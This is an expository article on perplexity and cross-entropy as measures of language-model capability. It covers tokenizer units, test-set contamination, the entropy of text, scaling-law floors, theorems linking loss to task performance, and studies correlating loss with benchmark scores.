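# Perplexity as a measure of language-model capability, and what human-level perplexity would show

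## Perplexity, cross-entropy and the entropy of text

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that it has not seen. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. Its perplexity is low if it gave high probability to the pieces that actually came next. Speech recognition researchers introduced the measure in the 1970s, and developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, still report it or a closely related measure. Pretraining, the first stage of building such a network, adjusts the network to lower its perplexity. Models with lower perplexity have usually been better at other tasks, so many people treat perplexity as a rough measure of general ability, and some ask what would follow if a model predicted text as well as a person does.

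### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In next-token prediction, the model reads the tokens so far and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities sum to 1. The evaluator records the probability the model gave to the actual next token, adds that token to the context, and repeats until the text ends. The test uses held-out text, which the developers keep out of training.

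Each token costs minus the logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2 the cost comes out in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and every further halving of the probability adds another. The average cost over the text is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log q(token i | the tokens before it)

In this formula, n is the number of tokens and q is the model's probability. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss if the loss is in bits, or e to the power of the loss if it is in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

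Suppose that a model gives four successive correct tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, for a total of 7 and a mean of 1.75. The perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.36, so the model was as uncertain as a predictor facing 3.36 equally likely options. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same result, since their product is 1/128 and the fourth root of 128 is about 3.36. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, define perplexity the second way, as the nth root of the inverse probability of a test text with n tokens. Taking the root removes the effect of length.

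The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that gives every correct token probability 1, and there is no upper limit. The course notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* point out that a model that gives each of V words equal probability has perplexity V, and that a model that gives zero probability to something that then occurs has infinite perplexity. Perplexity is exponential in cross-entropy, so halving it lowers cross-entropy by 1 bit per token, whether it falls from 20 to 10 or from 4 to 2.

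Jurafsky and Martin also show how much context helps. They trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962, the one that also looked at the previous word had 170, and the one that looked at the previous two had 109. The first word of context therefore reduced cross-entropy by about 2.5 bits per word, and the second by only about 0.6.

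Perplexity began as a way for Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center to compare the difficulty of speech recognition tasks. *Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks* (Jelinek et al., 1977) used counterexamples to show that neither vocabulary size, the obvious candidate, nor the number of words that can follow at each point is an adequate measure. In the group's figures, a task with a vocabulary of 1,011 words was easier than one with 250 words, with a perplexity per word of 6.41 compared with 7.74.

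### Tokens, units and test sets

A perplexity is always a perplexity per something. The four tokens of the example might make up a passage of three words and 18 characters, at 4.5 characters a token. Another tokenizer might cut the same passage into six tokens. If both models give the whole passage the same probability, 1/128, they have predicted it equally well, yet their scores differ:

| Unit | Number in the passage | Bits per unit | Perplexity per unit |
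|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 3 | 2.33 | 5.04 |
| Token, first tokenizer | 4 | 1.75 | 3.36 |
| Token, second tokenizer | 6 | 1.17 | 2.24 |
| Character | 18 | 0.39 | 1.31 |

This is why Jurafsky and Martin call two perplexities comparable only if the models use identical vocabularies. The usual way round the restriction is to divide the total cost by something that belongs to the text, such as its characters or its bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for bytes in UTF-8, the standard encoding of text on computers:

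bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2)

A model with a loss of 1.9 nats per token, on text that averages 4.5 bytes per token, has a perplexity of 6.7 and scores 0.61 bits per byte. Comparing its 1.9 nats per token with another model's 0.61 bits per byte would suggest a threefold gap, when the two losses are the same in different units. To calculate perplexity per word, *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) multiplies the loss in nats per token by the number of tokens per word and takes the exponential.

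Older results need the same care. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) reported that an IBM model scored 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose from 1961. The figure happens to match the 1.75 bits in the worked example, but it is per character. At 4.5 characters per token, it would be nearly 7.9 bits per token, a perplexity of about 235. Brown and colleagues predicted the corpus character by character so that competing groups would not have to agree on a vocabulary.

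Bits per byte removes the token count from the denominator, but whether this makes it neutral between tokenizers is disputed. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested the idea on untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Their scores differed by 0.88 bits per byte between two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000.

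They also prove that no metric can have all three properties one would want: only the true distribution scores best, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third. That seems the right one to give up when comparing how well two whole systems predict a text, because the tokenizer is part of the system and the advantage it gives before training is real. Bits per byte is less suitable for measuring how much the network itself has learned.

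Bits per byte does not correct for differences between test sets. A legal contract full of standard clauses is easier to predict than a poem. The validation set that *Byte Language Models* uses contains 18,523 documents from web pages, books, Reddit, scientific papers, program code and Wikipedia, and a different mixture would give the same model a different score. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) objects to comparing bits per byte across scripts, because the same content can take more bytes in one script than in another, so the total number of bits is divided by a larger number of bytes. The amount of preceding text also matters, since a model given only the last few hundred bytes has less information to predict from. A fair comparison therefore uses the same text and the same available context, and then converts the scores to a common unit.

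### Test text in the training data

A score on supposedly held-out text means little if the text was in the training data. A model that has memorised a passage gives each of its tokens a probability close to 1, so its loss on them is close to zero. In the worked example, if memorisation raised the probability of the third token from 0.125 to 0.9, the loss on that token would drop from 3 bits to 0.15 and the perplexity of the passage from 3.36 to about 2.05, though the model would be no better at predicting new text. Over a long test text of even difficulty, the loss falls roughly in proportion to the share memorised, so memorising a tenth of the text lowers the loss by about a tenth.

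Jurafsky and Martin call this data contamination and describe a subtler version, in which developers repeatedly test on the same text and keep the changes that happen to help. Brown and colleagues warned that even slight knowledge of the test sample can distort the result. If they had limited their model to the characters that occur in the Brown Corpus, instead of all 95 printable ones, the score would have been noticeably lower and no longer valid for English. Developers who train on much of the public web face a harder version of the problem, because copies and quotations of a test document can appear anywhere in the training data.

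### Entropy and excess loss

Even an ideal predictor would not reach a perplexity of 1 on ordinary text. After "She ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and nothing in the sentence settles which it will be. Write p for the true distribution of the next token in a given context, meaning the frequencies with which the source of the text would continue from that point, and q for the model's distribution. Tokens turn up with the frequencies of p and cost what q makes them cost, so the expected cost is

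H(p, q) = −Σ p log q

Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits this into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part, H(p), is the entropy, which depends only on the text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or excess loss, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The same identity holds for any model's loss when averaged over contexts, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses it to derive the lowest loss that a predictor can reach.

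If tea and coffee each have a true probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. A model that gives tea 0.75 and coffee 0.25 has a cross-entropy of about 1.21 bits, which is 0.21 bits more than the entropy. In perplexity, these two parts multiply rather than add, with the entropy contributing a factor of 2 and the model's error a factor of about 1.15.

An evaluator can measure only the sum. The entropy of natural text is unknown because nobody knows p. Counting what follows each context can't give a reliable estimate of p, because almost every context of more than a few words occurs only once, and as Jurafsky and Martin note, even the whole web is too small for such counts. A theorem of information theory gives the entropy from a single very long sample, but it assumes that the probabilities are known and that the process behind the text is stationary, which language is not, since its statistics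 drift over time.

A model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy of text, which is how Brown and colleagues used it, and a better model gives a tighter bound. The loss cannot give a lower bound, because a better predictor may always be found. For example, if a model is given the digits of π from somewhere in the middle and does not identify them, its loss is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per digit, the same as for random digits. A model that identifies them and can compute the next digit has a loss of zero. Nobody can rule out that some of the apparent randomness in ordinary prose is regularity of this sort. Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates of the entropy of English used human guesses instead of a model.

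Comparing two models doesn't require knowing the entropy of the text. When both predict the same text with the same context, the entropy cancels, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses. A researcher can therefore know that a model has improved by 0.05 bits per byte without knowing whether its remaining excess loss is 0.05 or 0.3 bits per byte.

### The constant in scaling laws

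Researchers have tried to find the floor by extrapolation. Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and the best-known formula for the trend comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 together with the model Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on held-out text, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. A and B set the size of the penalties for a finite model and finite data, and the exponents α and β set how fast those penalties shrink as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. Researchers train many models of different sizes and fit the five constants to the observed losses.

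*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) repeats Hoffmann and colleagues' interpretation of E as the entropy of natural text. Given the decomposition above, this interpretation assumes that the excess loss goes to zero as N and D grow. The excess might instead level off at a positive value because of the network design, the training method or a mismatch between the training and test text. E would then be the entropy plus that value.

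Limited context has a similar effect. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory partly on the fact that the entropy of the next token falls as the preceding text gets longer. Models with a short context window can at best reach the entropy given the text in that window, which is higher than the entropy given all the preceding text.

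These two effects push E above the entropy. The choice of formula can push the estimate either way, because estimating E means extrapolating to a region where nobody has trained a model. Some constant seems necessary, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports much poorer fits and badly underestimated exponents without one. But the same paper finds that the two-variable formula fits worse than standard machine-learning regression and finds no theoretical basis for it, whereas *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives it as a special case of a related law. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula and a more flexible one to training runs on program code, and the two gave different rates at which the best ratio of data to parameters rises with computing power. They may also give different values of E.

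*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte for the irreducible loss with 512 bytes of context, extrapolated from the losses of public models. The lowest loss among its reference models in that setting was 0.638, by Kimi-K2-Base. The paper is suitably cautious about the floor and runs its analysis with both values. Kimi-K2-Base could improve by 0.044 bits per byte under the lower floor and not at all under the higher one.

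### Base models and capability

Kimi-K2-Base is a base model, trained only to predict text. The models that most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers train them further on instructions, human preferences or rewards for correct answers. Post-training shifts a model's probabilities from what a typical document would contain next towards what a good answer would contain. As a result, the model's perplexity on ordinary text often gets worse even as the model becomes more useful. Claims that link perplexity to ability therefore apply mainly to base models.

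"Capability" here means performance on downstream tasks, meaning tasks other than predicting text, such as answering questions or writing code. Jurafsky and Martin regard a test in the actual application as the best evaluation and perplexity as a substitute that takes less work. In their experience the two usually correlate, but they advise confirming any improvement in perplexity on a real task.

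## What an average over tokens can hide

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains the solution to a problem, and 10 of the tokens, such as the digits of intermediate results, determine whether the answer is right. Model A gives each of these correct tokens a probability of 0.9, model B gives each of them 0.1, and the two predict the other 990 tokens equally well. The loss on each decisive token is 0.15 bits for A and 3.32 bits for B, a difference of 3.17 bits. The total difference is 31.7 bits, which averages only 0.032 bits per token over the whole text, so B's perplexity is about 2% higher than A's.

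A is far better than B at solving the problem. If each model samples the decisive tokens from its own probabilities, A gets all ten right about 35% of the time and B once in ten billion attempts. B could also match A's perplexity without getting any better at the problem, by predicting punctuation and common phrases slightly better. It would have to reduce its loss by 0.032 bits on each of the other 990 tokens, for instance by giving a correct token a probability of 0.511 instead of 0.5.

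The arithmetic shows that a small difference in perplexity can't rule out such a pair of models. It doesn't show that such a pair is likely, since models that learn from similar data presumably improve on hard and easy tokens together, at least roughly. An excess loss of exactly zero would rule the pair out, but real models have some excess loss, so it matters how much models with a small excess can still differ.

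In an older example from image modelling, *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) mixed a very good model with a useless one, so that 99% of the mixture's samples were noise. The mixture still gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it, so the negative log-likelihood per image rises by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the same increase would raise perplexity by less than half a percent, even though the model would write noise 99 times out of 100 when it generates without a prompt.

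Theis and colleagues also explained why this model could still be useful. Once it is given some real data, the noise component explains that data very poorly, so nearly all the weight moves to the good component. Classification then works about as well as with the good model alone, and by the same reasoning a text mixture would continue a real prompt well. The mixture's few nats of extra loss fall at the start of the text, where they do little harm to someone who supplies a prompt, whereas Model B's extra loss falls on the answer.

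### Wrong copies with a perplexity close to 1

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that this kind of hidden error must exist for a large class of models. In their task, the model reads a string of N zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and must copy the string exactly.

The proof assumes a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models. Its position embeddings, which encode where each token is, must belong to a class that includes most of those in use. The model always outputs its most probable bit, and its probabilities never fall below some tiny positive number. For at least one infinite string, the model must also copy the first n bits correctly for every n, giving each correct bit a probability of at least c, where c is more than one half.

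The main step uses a continuity theorem that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025. If two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, such a Transformer gives almost the same output probabilities for both. Flipping one bit changes only 1/N of the positions, so for large enough N, the flip can't shift the probabilities enough to change the output. Given the altered string, the model still outputs the original one, which is now wrong in one place.

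The loss on the altered string is an average over N bits. For every bit except the flipped one, the loss is about the same as before, at most roughly −log c. The loss on the flipped bit is much larger, but the floor on probabilities limits it, and its contribution to the average shrinks as 1/N. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, its loss on the altered string approaches zero as N grows, and its perplexity approaches 1. For a 1,000-bit string, if the model gives the correct value a probability of 0.9999 for each of 999 bits and 0.001 for the flipped bit, the perplexity is 1.007.

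Veličković and colleagues checked this on a small Transformer they trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model, which they prompted to copy. The original string was all zeros and the altered one ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the zeros mostly stayed high, but the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. Meanwhile, the two losses moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early.

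This is an existence result, so it doesn't give the string length needed for a given model or the number of inputs that have the problem. When the model samples its output instead of always taking the most likely bit, the conclusion holds only if the string is long enough and the model confident enough, and the theory doesn't cover the cases in between. Averaging also weakens the pressure to correct a wrong bit during training as the string gets longer, because one wrong bit among N contributes about 1/N of the training signal for that string. Almost nothing in the argument depends on the logarithm in the formula for perplexity, as Veličković and colleagues point out, so scoring only the tokens that matter might avoid the problem.

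### Accuracy, confidence and curves of equal perplexity

Scoring only the decisive tokens would not make perplexity equivalent to accuracy, though. Perplexity also depends on how confident a model is, and Veličković and colleagues studied this with a simple model of yes-or-no questions. The classifier gives its chosen answer the same probability c every time, and it is right in a fraction a of cases. When it is wrong, the correct answer had a probability of 1 − c. Its loss is therefore

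loss = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

Suppose that another classifier has confidence c′. Setting the two losses equal gives the accuracy a′ that it needs in order to tie:

a′ = [loss + log(1 − c′)] / [log(1 − c′) − log c′]

Plotting a′ against c′ gives a curve of equal perplexity. A classifier below the curve has a higher perplexity than the starting one, even if it is more accurate. Four invented classifiers show how far the two rankings can come apart:

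| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss in bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.722 | 1.65 |
| 77% | 0.80 | 0.782 | 1.72 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.795 | 1.74 |
| 88% | 0.99 | 0.810 | 1.75 |

The two most accurate classifiers have the worst perplexities. The classifier with 88% accuracy is overconfident, and each mistake adds 6.6 bits to its total loss. It would need an accuracy of just over 89% to tie with the classifier at the top. The classifier with 90% accuracy is underconfident and has a loss of about 0.74 bits even when it is right. In the paper's own curves, which start from a classifier that is right half the time, many increases in confidence require more than 5 to 10 percentage points of extra accuracy to keep perplexity the same. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100%.

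Perplexity is only partly responsible for this problem, which also comes from miscalibration, a mismatch between assigned probabilities and actual frequencies, and from readers wanting to know only how often a model is right. A classifier that assigns 99% probability to its answers but is right 88% of the time is giving false probabilities, and a measure of prediction should reflect that. If each of the four classifiers assigned its answers a probability equal to its accuracy, the losses would rank them in the same order as the accuracies, with 0.47 bits for the 90% classifier and 0.53 for the 88% one.

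Miscalibration is a particular risk on inputs unlike the training data. To test this, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to tell whether each contained an odd or even number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 steps over 5,000 steps and compared each copy's loss with its F1 score, a measure of how often it was right. On new strings of the lengths used in training, the correlation was −0.94, so lower loss went with better answers. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive. The copy with the best answers on those strings had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident. The experiment covers only one network on one artificial task, so it can't show how often the reversal happens in ordinary text. The task is also known to be hard for Transformers to extend to longer strings.

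### Which tokens cause a difference

Even when the better model or sentence has the lower perplexity, the advantage may come from unexpected tokens. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the advantage using minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in only one or a few words. They use the term "pivotal tokens" for the tokens that differ, which should account for the advantage.

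Each prompt that Prins and colleagues used contains both sentences of a pair, with a label for each. For instance, one prompt calls "Katherine can't help herself" grammatical and "Katherine can't help himself" ungrammatical. A second prompt swaps the sentences, so the labels are wrong. A model passes if its perplexity is lower on the correctly labelled prompt. The researchers tested the base versions of four open-weight models (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 0.3 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and averaged the results over four wordings and both orders of presentation.

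They then compared the two prompts token by token. For each token they took the absolute difference between its perplexities (here simply 1 divided by its probability) in the two prompts, and worked out what share of the total came from the pivotal tokens. A second version of the measure keeps the direction of the effect, takes the mean share of a pivotal token and subtracts the median share of all tokens. The results for this second version were roughly as follows:

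| Task | Pairs | Example of pivotal tokens | Share due to a pivotal token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 1,000 | waitresses / picture | up to about 50% |
| Gender agreement | 1,000 | herself / himself | up to about 50% |
| Stereotypes | 1,286 | poor / rich | up to about 50% |
| Ambiguity | 2,097 | tree, it / trees, them | highest, sometimes all |
| Nonsense words (control) | 250 | day / oos | up to about 60% |

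In every task, the pivotal tokens contributed more to the perplexity difference than the other tokens did, but they usually did not account for all of it. Part of it came from the full stops at the ends of sentences. Accuracy also did not track the pivotal tokens' share. On gender agreement and ambiguity, models could pass most of the tests even when those tokens did not account for most of the difference. In the control task, accuracy was high when the sentence made entirely of nonsense came first and dropped when the order changed.

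Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues other than the linguistic ones. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Swapping the sentences changes the context of every later token, so even an ideal predictor would show differences outside the pivotal words. Absolute differences never cancel, so small fluctuations across many tokens add up. If the paper's formula applies as written, the second measure also can't exceed 50% for two pivotal tokens, because it averages their shares, which add up to at most 100%. The ambiguity results exceed 50%, so this limit may not explain all the figures, but a value of 50% on the other tasks doesn't by itself show that half the difference came from elsewhere.

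The study does support the more modest claim that when short sentences differ by a single word, the difference in perplexity can be spread over words that have nothing to do with the question. So we can't assume that a difference between two models over millions of tokens comes from a particular skill without checking which tokens account for it.

### From near-optimal loss to classification error

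Some results, however, show that a low enough loss does guarantee something about tasks. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) starts by observing that many classification tasks amount to completing a sentence. To tell whether a film review is positive, one can add "This movie is" to the end and compare the probabilities of next words such as "good" and "interesting" with those of "bad" and "boring". A weighted sum of these probabilities then gives the label.

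They call a task natural if this works with the true next-word probabilities. More exactly, some weighted sum of those probabilities, with no weight larger than B in size, must have a classification loss of at most τ (a smooth stand-in for the error rate). For a language model whose loss is ε nats above the minimum, they prove that the best such classifier built on the model's probabilities satisfies

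classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/s)

Here s is roughly the share of the language model's text distribution that the task's texts make up. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two probability distributions can differ when the KL divergence between them is small. In each context, the squared error in the weighted sum is at most 2B² times the excess loss. Averaging over only the task's texts can increase the excess loss by at most a factor of 1/s, and taking the square root gives the bound.

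With B = 1, s = 1 and an excess of 0.02 nats, about 2% in perplexity, the second term is 0.2. If the task's texts make up only a thousandth of the distribution, the term rises to 6.3. A value that large guarantees nothing, since a classifier that ignores its input scores 1 under one common definition of classification loss. The excess would have to fall to 0.00002 nats to bring the term back to 0.2. The reason is the same as for models A and B. The whole excess could fall on the thousandth of the text that matters, where it would be a thousand times the average.

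The second term also depends on the size of the weights. If the telling words together have a probability of only 1%, the weights must be about 100 for the sum to reach 1, which makes the second term about 100 times larger. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this could be why adding a prompt such as "This movie is" helps, because it makes the telling words more probable and allows smaller weights.

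Nobody can confidently calculate the bound for a real model, because ε depends on the unknown entropy of text. Under the lower floor in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, the excess loss of Kimi-K2-Base is about 0.14 nats per token (at 4.5 bytes per token), and the second term would be 0.52 even if B and s were both 1. So the theorem explains why lower loss should help, but it may guarantee very little at current models' loss levels.

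The worst case is probably too pessimistic. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version in which s is replaced by a coefficient that measures how the model's errors are distributed. If the model's errors on the task's texts resemble its errors elsewhere, that coefficient is close to 1, however rare the texts are. Another version compares the model with the best model that has the same word vectors, instead of with a perfect predictor, which even that best model may be unable to match.

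Their experiments with a small GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, support the idea of sentence completion. The probabilities of 30 or fewer chosen words were enough to classify film reviews as positive or negative with 82.6% accuracy, or 85.4% with an added prompt. A classifier using the network's internal features reached 87.5%, and training the whole network on the task gave 91.4%. These results concern sorting texts into a few classes. The theorems don't cover writing a long answer or solving a problem in several steps, where one wrong token can spoil everything that follows.

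### Coverage of good answers

For tasks that require a written answer, it helps to ask how much probability the model gives to good answers as a whole. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made this precise. Let π be the distribution of answers in the training data and π̂ the model's distribution. Draw a prompt x and then an answer y from the data. The coverage profile is the probability that the model underrates this answer by a factor of N or more:

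Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

A low coverage profile is good, despite the name. N is also the number of attempts in Best-of-N, where the model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the best. If a good answer has a high probability in the data, but the model's probability for it is lower by a factor much larger than N, then N attempts will probably miss it. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works well if the model's coverage profile is good, and only then.

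Suppose the 990 ordinary tokens of the opening example are the prompt and the 10 decisive ones are the answer, which always follows that prompt in the data. Model A gives the answer a probability that is too low by a factor of 2.9, and model B by a factor of ten billion. With N = 100, only A covers the answer. If the ordinary tokens are instead part of the answer, and B has made up its deficit on them, both models give the full answer the same probability, so the coverage profile can't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues mention a variant that would, because it counts only the final answer and ignores the reasoning before it.

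The excess loss over a whole answer is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so the two quantities describe the same distribution. The loss gives its mean and the coverage profile its tail. With the excess measured in nats over the whole answer, this leads to a simple guarantee:

Cov_N ≤ excess loss / (ln N − 1)

The bound is weak for long answers. An excess of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, and lowering the bound to 10% would then take about 10^87 attempts.

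Models can have much better coverage than their loss implies. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and never occurs in the training data, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, even though it fails to cover only one case in 1,000. The main theorem in Chen and colleagues extends this to a wide range of models. Underrating a training answer by a factor of N adds log N to the training loss, so a model that did this to many of the answers could not be the one that fits them best. Chen and colleagues use this to derive a limit on coverage failures that does not explicitly depend on answer length and gets tighter as N grows.

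Coverage can get worse even as loss falls. Chen and colleagues trained a small Transformer to find paths through graphs. The reference path followed one rule in 90% of the training graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the model could not learn to tell the two kinds of graph apart. Excess loss kept falling during training, but coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model shifted probability away from the rarer rule to fit the common one more closely.

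A simplified version shows why. One model gives each rule's path a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit. A second gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and has a loss of 0.47 bits. On a single attempt, the second model is right 82% of the time and the first 50%. With eight attempts, the first model does better, missing the right path in only 0.4% of cases compared with 4.3% for the second. Which model is better depends on how many attempts the user can make and check.

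The theory assumes that the model can represent the data distribution, that prompts in later use resemble those in training, and that the data contain good answers reasonably often. It also treats training text as prompts with answers, although most pretraining text isn't divided that way. Nobody can directly measure the coverage profile or the entropy of text. Chen and colleagues expect coverage to matter for reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards correct answers, but they say the minimal conditions for it to work are unclear.

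Work on post-trained models partly fits this picture. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions and uses "coverage" in a more practical sense, meaning the tasks a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. Among the largest models tested, the post-trained version did better with few attempts, but the base model often solved more tasks with many. Among the smallest, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, post-training increased coverage because the base models lacked basic skills such as writing a valid call to a software tool. Gains on individual problems are harder to predict. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that one existing post-trained version of a base model was a better guide to what a new round of post-training would improve than any signal from the base model itself.

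## Predicting task performance from perplexity

Comparisons of base models have mostly found that the model that predicts text better also scores better on tasks. Two models with nearly equal perplexity can still, in principle, differ a great deal on a task. How strongly perplexity correlates with task performance depends on the task and on whether the models were trained on the same data.

### Correlations between models

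An early example is Meena, a Google chatbot. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained many versions of Meena to predict replies in public social media conversations. The versions differed in size, design and length of training. Crowd workers judged whether each of the chatbot's replies made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. For example, "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific. Each version's score was the average of the percentage of its replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

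Differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variance in this score when people chatted freely with the models, and 94% when the models replied to 1,477 fixed contexts. The best version had 2.6 billion parameters and a perplexity of 10.2 with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. It scored 72%, while people talking to each other scored 86%. Adiwardana and colleagues thought that a lower perplexity might make the human score attainable, though they were unsure whether the trend would continue. They also raised the score to 79%, halfway to the human score, by filtering the replies and tuning how the program chose among them. Neither change makes the network better at predicting text.

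All versions of Meena were trained on the same conversations. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the relation also holds between models from different developers, with different training data and tokenizers. "Compression" here is another word for prediction, because a model with a lower loss can encode a text in fewer bits. They tested 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in general knowledge, coding and mathematics. For these three areas, they measured bits per character on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers respectively, using at least about 100 million characters for each. They gave every model the same context window of 1,900 tokens.

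The Pearson correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that all the points lie on a falling straight line. Scores typically deviated from the line by about 3 percentage points, no more than rewording a prompt can cause. Loss on web pages predicted mathematics scores much less accurately than loss on mathematics papers. For mathematics problems that the models solved by writing programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than loss on either alone.

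Huang and colleagues call the relation "a universal principle", but 31 models are too few to support that claim. They included only well-trained models, and they left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics results because those models had probably seen some of the benchmark material in training. The Qwen models scored higher than their loss predicted. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to measure ability, but their scores also show that a developer can raise a benchmark score without a matching fall in loss. DeepSeek's coding models also scored higher than their loss predicted, and Huang and colleagues suspected task-specific training data but could not confirm it. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether a relation found for natural language should carry over to code, given code's strict formal rules.

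Holding the training data fixed removes much of this uncertainty. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and design. On 12 sets of test questions, models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how many tokens they had trained on. Points read off the published training curves of Meta's LLaMA models showed the same pattern, except early in the largest model's training.

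For three of the four benchmarks that the two studies share, the correlations were as follows:

| Benchmark | Content | Correlation across developers (Huang and colleagues) | Correlation with fixed data (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choosing the likely continuation of an everyday scene | −0.88 | −0.99 |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| MMLU | exam questions from many subjects | −0.89 | −0.90 |

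Besides fixed data, the range of losses probably contributed to the stronger correlations on the first two. Du and colleagues tested copies of their models saved throughout training, which cover a wider range of losses than finished models do, and a wider range tends to strengthen a correlation.

MMLU gains almost nothing because its relation to loss isn't a straight line. Until the loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9, if the loss is in nats), every model scored about 25%, the same as guessing among four options. Below 2.2, scores rose steadily. The same happened on C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions, and on the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The other eight tasks improved from the start. The value of 2.2 depends on this training text and tokenizer, so it isn't a threshold for other models. But a researcher who had seen only models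 with a loss above 2.2 couldn't have predicted the later improvement from these four scores.

### The 2021 dispute about smooth loss and sudden abilities

Researchers had argued about this kind of surprise in an online discussion in 2021. Matthew Barnett presented a chart of the best results on the Penn Treebank, a standard test set of newspaper text. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, was ahead of the trend, but he estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same result in another one or two years. He therefore considered GPT-3 fairly predictable.

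Gwern Branwen, a writer known for his essays on scaling, replied that the chart left out everything that made GPT-3 important. He argued that no one could tell from the numbers alone that a model at 0.80 bits per character will be useful, while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Someone who extends the line can predict when loss will reach a given value, but not at what value a model will learn new tasks from a few examples, earn enough to pay for its successor or be able to hack computers. Branwen accepted that a low enough perplexity would show that a model had reached human level, but thought this information would come too late to be useful.

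He also suggested that loss may be so smooth because it is the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate improvements, each of which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Their sudden phases come at different times, so they average out. If that is right, we can't use the smoothness of the total to predict how suddenly any one ability will arrive.

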